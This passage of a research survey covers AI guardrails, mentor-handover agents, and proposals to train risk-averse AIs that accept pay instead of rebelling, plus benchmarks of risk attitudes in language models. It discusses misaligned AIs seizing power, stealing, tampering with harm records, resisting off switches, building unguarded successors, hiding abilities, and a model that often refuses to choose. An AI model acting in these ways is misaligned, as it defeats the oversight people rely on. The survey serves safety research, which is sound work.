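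The guarantee is weak at this α. If the high-risk model is true, the theorem guarantees only a 50% chance that it stays in the set, since 0.05 is half its prior weight. The test will mislead the guardrail 30% of the time. To raise the guaranteed chance to 95%, the designer must set α below 0.005. With independent tests, the guardrail would then need about three passes in a row before it allowed the quick method, and the chance of three passes in a row under the high-risk model is 2.7%.

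In this example, the prior weight of the true model is easy to look up. A real designer does not know which model is true, so they can only guess its prior weight and therefore the right α.

Bengio and colleagues derive a simpler rule for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It multiplies each model's weight by that model's estimate of the probability of harm, finds the model with the largest product, and uses that model's estimate. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not give the amount required. In the example, the simpler rule would still veto the quick method after one pass and allow it after two.

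An agent might also tamper with the record of harm instead of avoiding harm. As long as the record is accurate, no evidence can distinguish a model that predicts actual harm from one that predicts recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both models in the set until the record first fails. If tampering counts as harmful under the model of actual harm, the guardrail can veto the first attempt.

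### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem with ten options. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines each option's average reward, so there are 1,024 possible models, which the agent initially weights equally. Each reward includes random noise with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best option, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every option.

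The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several limits on the chance of harm. They compared their two rules with a guardrail that averages over all models and one that uses the true model.

- With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. This happened even at the more permissive limits.
- With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Up to a point the extra risk brought more reward, but at a limit of 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it.
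- With α in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that averages, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.
- The simpler rule, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as cautious as the main rule with a low α.

The last guardrail, which used the true model, still allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1 because the limit applies to each step separately. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is about 93%. To keep the total below 5%, the limit would have to be about 0.2% per step. Longer tasks need lower limits to keep the total risk the same.

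Each model in the experiment has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees little at practical settings of α, and nothing once α is above about 0.001. The guardrail overestimated the true chance of harm far more often than the theorem requires. But for actions whose true chance of harm was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. Most of its overestimates were for safer actions, where they matter less.

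Averaging may look better here than elsewhere because the experimenters drew the hidden vector from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This made the agent's average as well calibrated as possible. The case for a cautious set is strongest when the prior is doubtful, and the bandit experiment does not test that case.

### Extending the range of rewards

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the feared set with a single prior. This prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. If the expected value of its best policy falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them.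 This probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

L has much the same role as β. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the mentor takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L = 999.

Ebtekar and Cohen say the 2020 agent is more complicated than theirs, has a looser safety bound, and comes with no rate at which it catches up with its mentor. They prove that their agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor in a share of steps that shrinks towards zero at a known rate. They also prove that its own policy will never be the first to cause E if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L. Their bound on the expected number of safety takeovers is proportional to L, so protection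 against an event that takes 40 bits to recognise could allow more than a trillion takeovers.

Because the agent maximises expected value under one prior, its own plans are time-consistent. But it does not always carry them out, because a mentor sometimes takes over and Ebtekar and Cohen have the agent plan as if this would never happen. Planning this way has a benefit, since an agent that expected to lose control might try to prevent it, just as an agent that expects someone to press its off switch might try to stop them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust than an off switch because the trigger is internal to the agent, but they warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

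The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so the safeguard may stop it from achieving results that require more skill than any mentor has. Cohen and Hutter's theorem has the same drawback because it covers all unprecedented events, not just harmful ones.

### Approximate models and missing models

A real system would have to use a learned approximation of these ideal agents. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) examines when such an approximation would still call the mentor at the right times, using a simplified version of Ebtekar and Cohen's agent with a fixed number of steps. Let b be a bound on the error in the probabilities that the learned model gives to whole episodes. The learned and ideal agents make the same decision if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than (L + 1)b plus an allowance for planning errors.

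The threshold is −1 and no value can exceed 1, so with L = 999 the guarantee can cover a decision not to call the mentor only if b is below 0.002. Suwandi also gives a more cautious rule that never misses a call the ideal agent would make, but it calls the mentor at every step if b is 0.002 or more.

Errors can also be much larger in rare situations. If a situation arises once in 1,000 training episodes, the bound on the model's error from that point on is 1,000 times the bound for a whole episode. The agent may need a mentor most in these rare situations.

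A learned agent that asks for help exactly when the ideal agent would can still be unsafe when it acts without asking. In one of Suwandi's examples, two tasks are equally likely, and the action that succeeds in one fails in the other. A tiny error leads the learned agent to choose a different action from the ideal agent. Neither agent asks the mentor for help, and the learned agent always fails at one of the tasks, where the ideal agent always succeeds.

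The guarantees also depend on having the true model on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two models, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other. If each model gives its favoured side a 60% chance, an excess of 100 heads or tails is typical after 10,000 tosses, and gives odds of more than 10^17 to one in favour of a false model. A guardrail that dropped unlikely models would then consider only one of the two at a time, and if their predictions of harm differed, it would keep switching between allowing and blocking the same action.

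*Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes a more stable failure. An agent chooses between two actions based on its estimated chance of being caught. If every estimate its models allow is too low, it stays overconfident whatever it observes, and if every estimate is too high, it stays pessimistic. A smaller α or a larger β cannot help in either case, because it only returns models the agent already has to consideration.

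Wrong assumptions about the mentor can be just as damaging. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) examines an agent that learns about the world from an expert's results and assumes that the expert always acts optimally. If the expert sometimes errs, the agent draws conclusions from a false model, and a hostile expert can steer it towards the worst possible belief. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids part of this problem because it does not treat the mentor's choice of action as evidence about the world, but it still hands control to the mentor, whoever that is.

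LawZero, a Montreal organisation with which Bengio and three of his co-authors are affiliated, has begun work on a practical guardrail. It plans to use a system called Scientist AI to estimate whether another AI's actions would cause harm and to block those that would. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. Even if, as LawZero maintains, such a predictor involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, whoever deploys the guardrail must still choose a limit on harm, and in the bandit experiment the agent lost most of its reward at the most cautious settings.

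Bengio and colleagues list several problems that a working guardrail would have to solve. Computing the weights exactly is infeasible with a realistic number of models, and finding the plausible model that predicts the most harm is a hard search that the guardrail must repeat for every action. They suggest training neural networks to do both quickly. But neural networks make errors, and the agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the networks underestimate.

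## Constant absolute risk aversion as a training target

Guardrails and mentors protect against harm that some plausible model predicts. They help less if the AI has goals its developers did not intend and can find ways around the safeguards. Another approach is to make the AI cautious in pursuing its goals, since those goals may turn out wrong.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for this approach in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would try to seize power because it has little to lose. They want companies to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. A misaligned AI would then prefer a small, reliable wage to a gamble on taking over, so people could pay it to cooperate. Companies would still try to give AIs good goals, and risk aversion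 would be a safeguard in case they failed.

A footnote to the online summary of *Risk-Averse AIs* distinguishes this training target from risk-averse reinforcement learning. Thornley and MacAskill want an agent that is cautious about what it owns, whereas the algorithms in earlier sections make an agent cautious about its return, the score that training tries to maximise.

### What cooperation would cost

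The target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth, meaning its net worth plus the present value of its future income. This utility function ranks gambles exactly as the entropic risk measure does. In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, so the AI takes a sure $40 over a fair coin toss for $100, which it values at about $38.

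Suppose the AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success. Failure leaves it with nothing, and success brings W dollars, where W can be as large as we like. If the AI cooperates, people promise it x dollars, and it gives them a 51% chance of keeping their word. The utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of W can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. The AI therefore cooperates if

0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

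This rearranges to exp(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, or x > 100 · ln 51 ≈ 393.18. An offer of $394 is enough, even if a successful rebellion would bring the whole universe. With p for the chance of payment and s for the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the general condition is

x > (1/α) · ln(p/(p − s)).

The price now depends only on α and the two probabilities, not on the size of the prize. It would be about $81 if the AI were 90% sure of being paid, and about $622 if it were only 50.1% sure. If p is no higher than s, no offer is large enough. By comparison, a risk-neutral AI facing the original 50% and 51% chances would require about 98% of the universe.

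The $394 is a present value, equivalent to a permanent wage of about 10¢ a day for an AI that discounts future income at 10% a year. If the AI produces 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, that wage comes to about 1.2¢ per million tokens, roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more. Paying more leaves room for error in estimating how cautious the AI is and how much it trusts people, and it may also be what people owe to AIs that matter morally. They would pay every running copy separately, because a copy may not care about money that goes to other copies.

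### How much risk aversion to aim for

Since the price is proportional to 1/α, a more risk-averse AI is cheaper to pay. But a very risk-averse AI prefers a small, near-certain theft to a larger payment it is less sure of. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01, the theft has an expected utility of 0.99 · (1 − exp(−0.1)) ≈ 0.09 and cooperation about 0.50, so the AI cooperates. At α = 0.1, the theft has an expected utility of about 0.63 and cooperation at most 0.51, so the AI steals however much people offer.

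The same calculation gives a threshold for any α. If the amount stolen would exceed (1/α) · ln(0.99/0.48), or about 0.72/α, the AI prefers a theft with a 99% chance of success to a payment of any size that it expects to receive with probability 51%.

| α per dollar | Price of cooperation | Theft that beats any payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $39 | above $7.24 |
| 0.01 | $393 | above $72 |
| 0.0001 | $39,300 | above $7,240 |
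| 0.000001 | $3.93 million | above $724,000 |

The $10 theft makes α = 0.01 look safer than it is, because the same AI would steal $100 if it were 99% sure of success. Raising the wage would not prevent this, but making the AI more confident that it will be paid might. If it were 90% sure of being paid a large sum, it would steal only if the theft were worth more than about $240.

An AI with α = 0.000001 is close to risk-neutral about ordinary sums. For example, it is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Keeping it from rebelling would cost almost $4 million in present value, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day of superintelligent work could easily be worth more than that. They conclude that companies can aim for a wide range of α and still afford the cost if training misses the target.

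### Why exponential utility

Some other risk-averse utility functions put no limit on the value of a takeover. With u(w) = √w and the same 50% and 51% chances, the AI would want about 96% of whatever a successful rebellion would bring. CARA limits the utility of a takeover to 1. Some other functions, such as u(w) = −1/w, also have an upper bound, so boundedness alone is not a reason to choose CARA over them.

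Its distinctive advantage is that wealth does not change its choices. Adding a sure amount w₀ to every option multiplies every exp(−αx) by the same factor, exp(−αw₀), and leaves the ranking alone. The same is true of background risk, meaning any uncertain income Y that is independent of the choice, because

E[exp(−α(X + Y))] = E[exp(−αX)] · E[exp(−αY)].

As Thornley and MacAskill note, this makes CARA a bad model of people, who usually take more risk as they get richer, but a good target for AIs. An AI that has saved up its wages is no more willing to gamble than before. It is also reluctant to invest. If shares return 5% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%, an AI with α = 0.01 would hold only about $125 in shares, whether it owned $1,000 or $1 million.

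Wealth independence also makes the preference easy to reward accurately. A trainer who offers the AI a choice between gambles can calculate which one it should choose without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. Apart from risk neutrality, no other attitude to risk has this property.

CARA agents also resist an argument that might persuade other cautious agents to give up their caution. For example, an agent that uses CVaR at q = 0.5 refuses a bet with an even chance of winning $120 or losing $50, because the worst half of cases is the $50 loss. But it values 100 independent plays at about $2,800, because the wins and losses largely average out. If it expects to face the bet 100 times, it has a reason to accept every time. The same reasoning applies to 100 copies that pool their winnings.

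A CARA agent has no such reason, because the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. At α = 0.02, one play is worth about −$17 and 100 plays are worth about −$1,700. The agent therefore refuses the whole series, even though the series gains $3,500 on average and has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of losing money. This refusal would be a fault in an investor, but it is useful if the worry is that an AI will persuade itself to take risks.

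### Getting useful work from a cautious AI

A cautious AI need not be cautious with other people's money. Hedge funds face the same problem with traders who are risk-averse about their own wealth, and they solve it through the structure of pay. For a CARA agent, the right pay is easy to calculate. Suppose a user wants the AI to maximise the expected value of a profit m that can be anything from 0 to M. The user pays

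P(m) = −(1/α) · ln(1 − 0.9m/M),

which makes the AI's utility equal to 0.9m/M. At α = 0.01, the AI earns nothing for no profit, about $60 for half the maximum and about $230 for all of it. Its pay rises faster than the profit, by just enough to cancel its risk aversion.

Thornley and MacAskill apply the same idea to training in a method they call payment-augmented reinforcement learning. The trainer pays the AI real money for each reward it earns and chooses the amounts so that the AI's expected utility rises whenever its expected return does. Ordinary training for skill then also trains the AI towards CARA. The method needs tasks with more than two possible returns, because with only two the AI should maximise its chance of the better one, whatever its attitude to risk.

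Payment may also get a misaligned AI to use abilities it would rather hide. Suppose a safety task would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe to do it, but an AI with α = 0.01 would require about $2. When people cannot judge the work immediately, as with AI safety research, they can promise to pay once they can judge it. If that takes five years, the $393 becomes about $633.

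The success of CARA training depends on whether an AI that learns to be cautious with small sums would also be cautious when it had a real chance to take over, and trainers can't safely test this. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic because CARA is simple, easy to reward and compatible with many final goals. The evidence so far is limited to hypothetical gambles and small models (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026; Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026).

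### Would the AI keep this preference?

An AI that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe might decide on reflection that its preference is foolish. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would face no pressure to change it. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) maximises expected utility, so it is safe from the usual money pumps, and the arguments about long runs and many copies don't move it.

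This reply is right if α stays fixed in one unit of value. But wealth here is a present value, and the date to which it is discounted changes as time passes. The AI has to measure α either in money as valued on the day it started or in money as valued on the current day. The following test of the difference is not from Thornley and MacAskill.

Suppose the AI has α = 0.01 and discounts at 10% a year. In ten years it will choose between a sure $42 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The $100 has a present value of about $38.55, so the gamble is worth −100 · ln(½ + ½ · exp(−0.3855)) ≈ $17.43 today. That equals about $45 in year ten, which is more than $42, so the AI plans to gamble. If in year ten it applies α = 0.01 to year-ten dollars instead, it values the gamble at about $38 and takes the $42.

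A trader could profit from the reversal. If the AI starts with a claim to the $42, it would pay up to about $3.20 in year-ten money to swap the claim for the gamble now, and up to about $4 to swap back later. To stay consistent, the AI must lower the α it applies to money of the day, to about 0.0039 after ten years, as the discounting rule for the entropic measure requires.

The main text and appendices of *Risk-Averse AIs* do not discuss whether α applies to money discounted to the first day or afresh to each day's money, and they appear to assume each in different places. The payment rule for training discounts everything back to the start, so α applies to first-day money. But in describing the 10¢ wage, Thornley and MacAskill say that an AI offered a choice between a 50% chance of universal domination and a 51% chance of continued pay will choose the pay "every time". With a constant wage,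 that holds only if α applies afresh to each day's money.

An AI with a fixed α would behave differently. After ten years, the remaining wages would be worth $394 in that day's money but only about $152 in first-day money. Cooperating would have an expected utility of about 0.40, compared with 0.50 for rebelling, so the AI would rebel. The wages it has already spent do not affect the comparison, because its choices do not depend on its past wealth. No stream of wages with a finite present value could secure its cooperation for ever, because the value of the remaining wages in first-day money shrinks towards zero.

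The problem is manageable in practice. Paying 100 times the minimum (about $10 a day) postpones the crossing point by about 48 years, and a lump sum of about $1,020 at the end of ten years' service would keep the full $393 at stake throughout. A company still has to choose between a fixed α and a fresh one. A fixed α keeps the AI's plans consistent, but its wage in the money of the day must rise. A constant wage is enough with a fresh α, but the AI can foresee that it will overturn its own plans. It would want today to make its future self less risk-averse, which is the kind of pressure to change that Thornley and MacAskill say is hard to find.

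The recursive version of the entropic measure applies the same α at every step and discounts the result, so the AI would plan to take the $42 and then take it. But this AI no longer maximises the expected utility of its wealth, and it would pay for early news that it cannot use.

Other changes of unit raise the same difficulty. If α stays at 0.01 per dollar while prices double, the AI becomes twice as risk-averse about the goods it buys, because each now costs twice as many dollars. If the cost of computing falls, an AI paid in dollars becomes less cautious about computing power. The designer has to specify the unit α is measured in, and training on dollar gambles may not determine which unit the AI uses.

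### Objections and replies

The condition p > s fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. If such an AI were certain of receiving $800, its utility would be 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. But if it were only 95% sure of being paid, a chance of success above 95% would be enough. Critics therefore suspect that risk aversion only delays a takeover until it is likely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method will not restrain extremely powerful AIs. They hope to use weaker ones first, paying them to look for security flaws, monitor other systems and help align their successors. Risk aversion would provide time for this work, and the outcome would depend on whether the work is good enough and finished early enough.

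A related worry is that delay removes the warning signs. In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argues that it might be better for AIs to try early and fail, because a failed attempt would be strong evidence of misalignment. The reply is that an AI will not try unless its chance of success is significant, perhaps more than 1%, and that is a large risk to take for evidence. It would be safer to give a cautious AI some money to spend freely, because its purchases, such as paperclips, would show its developers what it wants. When a reader raised the same point with Forethought, the answer was that paid disclosure would have an effect similar to a warning shot, without the damage.

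The critic objects that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a deal made in a laboratory. Developers might also keep retraining until their AIs stopped accepting deals, which could select for AIs with worse motives. And a cautious schemer, the critic adds, might take no deals at all. Even so, the critic thinks risk-averse AIs would probably be better than risk-neutral ones if developers could choose. The two sides mainly disagree about how convincing the evidence from deals would be and whether the training would generalise.

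Exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so a CARA agent gives very heavy weight to large losses. At α = 0.01, a loss of 2,000 units has a utility of about −485 million. A one-in-100-million chance of such a loss outweighs any gain, and the AI would refuse an instruction that carried that risk. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that cares only about human welfare but might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future.

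They reply that payment helps here too, because the AI can spend its wages on its goals before or during a disaster, and it values softening a disaster almost as much as preventing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that a successful rebellion would prevent. If the AI rebels, it has a 10% chance of facing the disaster. It narrowly prefers to cooperate, which gives it a 9.8% chance of facing the disaster unpaid and a 10.2% chance of facing it with $394 to spend.

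The same reasoning shows how much extra risk the AI will accept when it follows an instruction. Suppose it has a chance m of receiving and spending its pay in a disaster. It roughly compares the chances of a disaster that its pay does not soften, so it will accept an increase in the probability of disaster by a factor of up to 1/(1 − m). The factor is 2 for m = 50%, 10 for m = 90%, and 1,000 for m = 99.9%. When the initial risk is tiny, an ordinary instruction could easily multiply it by more than that. The reply also fails if nobody gets paid in the disaster or the money achieves nothing. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefer AIs that follow instructions within firm constraints.

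If a developer can steer an AI with $394, an outsider might be able to as well. The upper limit on the AI's utility helps prevent this. If the AI thinks its developer has a 51% chance of paying $394, and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying anything, it will refuse the outsider even if the offer is the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers to be more credible than outsiders, because developers can build up a record of payment and any outside offer might be a test. But if the AI came to believe an outsider had a 60% chance of paying, an offer of about $180 would be enough to win it over. A developer that broke its promises, or often tested its AIs with false offers, could easily lose its advantage.

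### Matching the user's attitude instead

Thornley and MacAskill choose one attitude to risk for every AI because it makes the AI safer. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, start from the risk attitudes of the people an AI works for. They cite evidence that most people, in most circumstances, depart from expected utility maximisation by being somewhat risk-averse. If so, it seems an AI acting for them should be risk-averse too.

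They leave this open. They think the answer depends on what alignment should achieve, what risk attitudes are and why they matter to people, how the AI relates to its user, and how such systems work and perform. For example, an AI that carries out a user's orders may have more reason to copy the user's attitude to risk than one that gives expert advice.

The two proposals concern different quantities, so they can sometimes be combined. A CARA agent can be cautious about its own pay while treating the user's money as the user would. For example, if the user has square-root utility, replacing m/M with √(m/M) in the payment formula makes the AI rank gambles over the user's money as the user does. Both are then indifferent between a sure $2,500 for the user and an even chance of $10,000 or nothing.

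This works only if the user also maximises expected utility. Someone who makes the usual choices in Allais's problem does not maximise expected utility, so no payment that depends only on the final profit can make a CARA agent reproduce those choices. An AI that matched such a user directly could also copy the user's inconsistency over time. With the rank-dependent rule r(p) = p², it would plan to gamble in the two-branch coin example and then take the sure 4 after heads. The developer would still have to decide whether to follow the user's first preference or the later one.

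### Doubt about the odds

CARA describes caution about known odds. Like any law-invariant rule, it cannot produce the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problem, so it expresses no ambiguity aversion. The 50% and 51% in the example are the AI's own best guesses, and if it is unsure of either probability, only its average estimate affects its choice.

This could matter a great deal because an AI has little experience of rebelling or being paid. Suppose it thinks the chance of payment is between 30% and 72%, with an average of 51%. Suppose also that it thinks the chance of a successful rebellion is between 10% and 90%, with an average of 50%. A CARA agent with a single prior uses the averages and still requires $394 to cooperate. A maxmin agent with the same utility function uses the lowest chances, 30% and 10%, and cooperates for about $41.

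Ambiguity aversion can also make it harder to win an AI's cooperation with payment. Suppose the AI knew that a rebellion had exactly a 50% chance of success but was unsure whether people would pay it as promised. A maxmin agent would compare that 50% with its lowest estimate of the chance of being paid, 30%, and rebel however much people offered. A long record of kept promises would do more to persuade such an AI than a CARA agent, because it would raise the lowest estimate as well as the average.

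## Risk attitudes measured and trained in language models

The case for paying cautious AIs to cooperate depends partly on how language models treat risk and how far training can change that. Researchers have begun to test both, mostly with hypothetical gambles described in prompts.

### Finding a model's certainty equivalent

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens and nothing. The guaranteed amount ran from 5 to 15 in steps of one, and each model faced each choice 50 times. A model that preferred the gamble to 7 guaranteed tokens but preferred 8 guaranteed tokens to the gamble had a certainty equivalent of about 7.5.

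The gamble has an expected value of 10. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie will choose the gamble over a sure 9 but accept a sure 10, so its measured certainty equivalent is about 9.5.

The researchers also changed details that should not affect a genuine preference. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether the eleven choices appeared together or separately, and whether the model explained its reasoning. For the newest models, they added 37 rewordings, such as "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance", and 31 extra sentences, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer.

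Among fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, the full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. An entropic agent with α of about 0.05 per token would have the same certainty equivalent as GPT-4.1. The smaller models changed less regularly, but every version of GPT-5.6 came within half a token of risk neutrality.

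Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate each option's expected value and choose the highest. Early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the choices together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. A calculation also gives the same answer however the question is worded, which would explain why newer models choose more consistently.

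However, the test cannot detect mild caution. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per token values this gamble at 9.50. It makes the same eleven choices as a risk-neutral agent that takes the sure 10, although the two would behave very differently with a million tokens at stake.

### The Claude models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 does not fit the trend. The first column below gives the standard deviation of a model's certainty equivalent across repeats of the same prompt. The other two give the largest difference in certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt. All figures are in tokens, and lower numbers mean a more consistent model.

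| Model | Same prompt | Order of options | Choices together or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text describes Opus 5 as much more stable than the other three, but its figures show that it is the least stable of the four on every measure.

Opus 5's choices also depended on who would receive the tokens. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a person. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, was similarly cautious for a person, at 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.50 for all three. When the prompt attached consequences to the tokens, such as extra computing hardware for an AI or $10 per token for a person, most models became more cautious. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were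 towards the sure amount.

The researchers then described thirteen realistic situations, and Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. In one, it managed a teachers' pension fund and had to choose between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. It noted that the risky option had the higher expected return, but chose the certain return because the pensioners could not easily absorb a loss.

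In another situation, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review for certain, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, explaining that human oversight catches its errors and that it does not value independence for its own sake. This choice is weak evidence about its attitude to risk, because the gamble averages 45, and even a risk-neutral agent would take the 14 if it preferred less autonomy. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a model's caution from how much it values having more of something.

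They report that a later model, Opus 5.5, is even more risk-averse and very often refuses to choose. They worry that leading models may be moving towards two extremes, with some refusing too much and others maximising expected value whatever the situation. A single test can miss such differences. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral when choosing tokens for itself, but the most risk-averse of the models tested on large sums of money.

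### Caution at higher stakes

In the money test, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, with equal probability. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value. The last two rows are calculations, included for comparison, that treat each payoff as the agent's whole wealth.

| Chooser | Expected value of $10 | Expected value of $10 million |
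|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% | under 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Square-root utility | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar | 1.3% | 50% |

The four newer models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but much more slowly than a CARA agent would. Reproducing Opus 5's choices would require an α of about 0.04 per dollar at low stakes and about 0.0000001 per dollar at high stakes. Models need special training to acquire the attitude that Forethought recommends.

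Ordinary safety training seems to make models more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and concluded that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion. A 10% higher ethics score reduced a model's appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The drift at OpenAI is compatible with this finding, because successive generations also differ in size and arithmetic skill, which could affect their risk attitudes too.

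### Training on small gambles

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether training at low stakes affects choices at astronomical stakes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose between gambles with prizes of up to $100 as a CARA agent would. They then offered it choices between a "Cooperate" option, with a good chance of a moderate payoff, and a "Rebel" option, with a lower chance of an enormous payoff.

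Before training, the model chose Cooperate about 2% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives these rates after training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, raised the rate to about 70%.
- Tie training, which replaces some of those answers with cases in which the best options are equally good, also reached about 70%.
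- Preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%.
- Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, reached 39%.

The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods, so gaps of a few points between methods probably mean little. It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

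The effect is large, given that the stakes rose by 98 orders of magnitude. But a model that cooperates 70% of the time still rebels the other 30%. If its choices were independent, it would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The researchers say the training is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

Some papers use "risk-averse" to describe the training method rather than the model's own preferences. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) concentrates training on the prompts where a model scores worst, and reports a higher average reward on those prompts than other methods achieve. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model to accept different CVaR levels, so a user could choose the level when running it. A model trained this way could score well on difficult prompts and still gamble with its own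 resources.

### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a model risk aversion without showing it any menus of gambles. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitution also includes the CARA formula with α = 0.01 per dollar and an instruction to write out calculations.

A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acts as the teacher. The student, which does not have the constitution in its prompt, answers 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise. For each token of the answer, training compares the probabilities the student and teacher gave that token and moves the student's towards the teacher's.

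The twelve versions of the constitution differ in the number of worked examples, whether the statements describe an identity or a procedure, and whether they include sample values of the utility function. The researchers tested them on two Qwen and two Gemma models and reran three of the earlier methods for comparison. The table shows how often each model chose the cautious option at astronomical stakes.

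| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Tie training | Preference optimisation | Best constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% | 97% |

No method works well on all four models. Fine-tuning, which took Qwen3-8B to about 70%, reaches only 12% on the larger Qwen model. Character training is best on both Gemma models but adds only three points on the smaller Qwen model. The comparison favours character training, because the researchers picked the best of twelve constitutions on this benchmark but ran every other method only once.

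On Gemma-4-31B, the average over medium, high and astronomical stakes ranged from 45% to 91% depending on how the constitution was worded. Statements of identity worked better than procedures on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

### Unfamiliar formats

Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format of the decision. They hid it inside a larger task, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget. None of the methods used these formats in training. The table gives the average share of cautious choices that match the target.

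| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Tie training | Preference optimisation | Best constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 55% | 57% | 52% | 90% |
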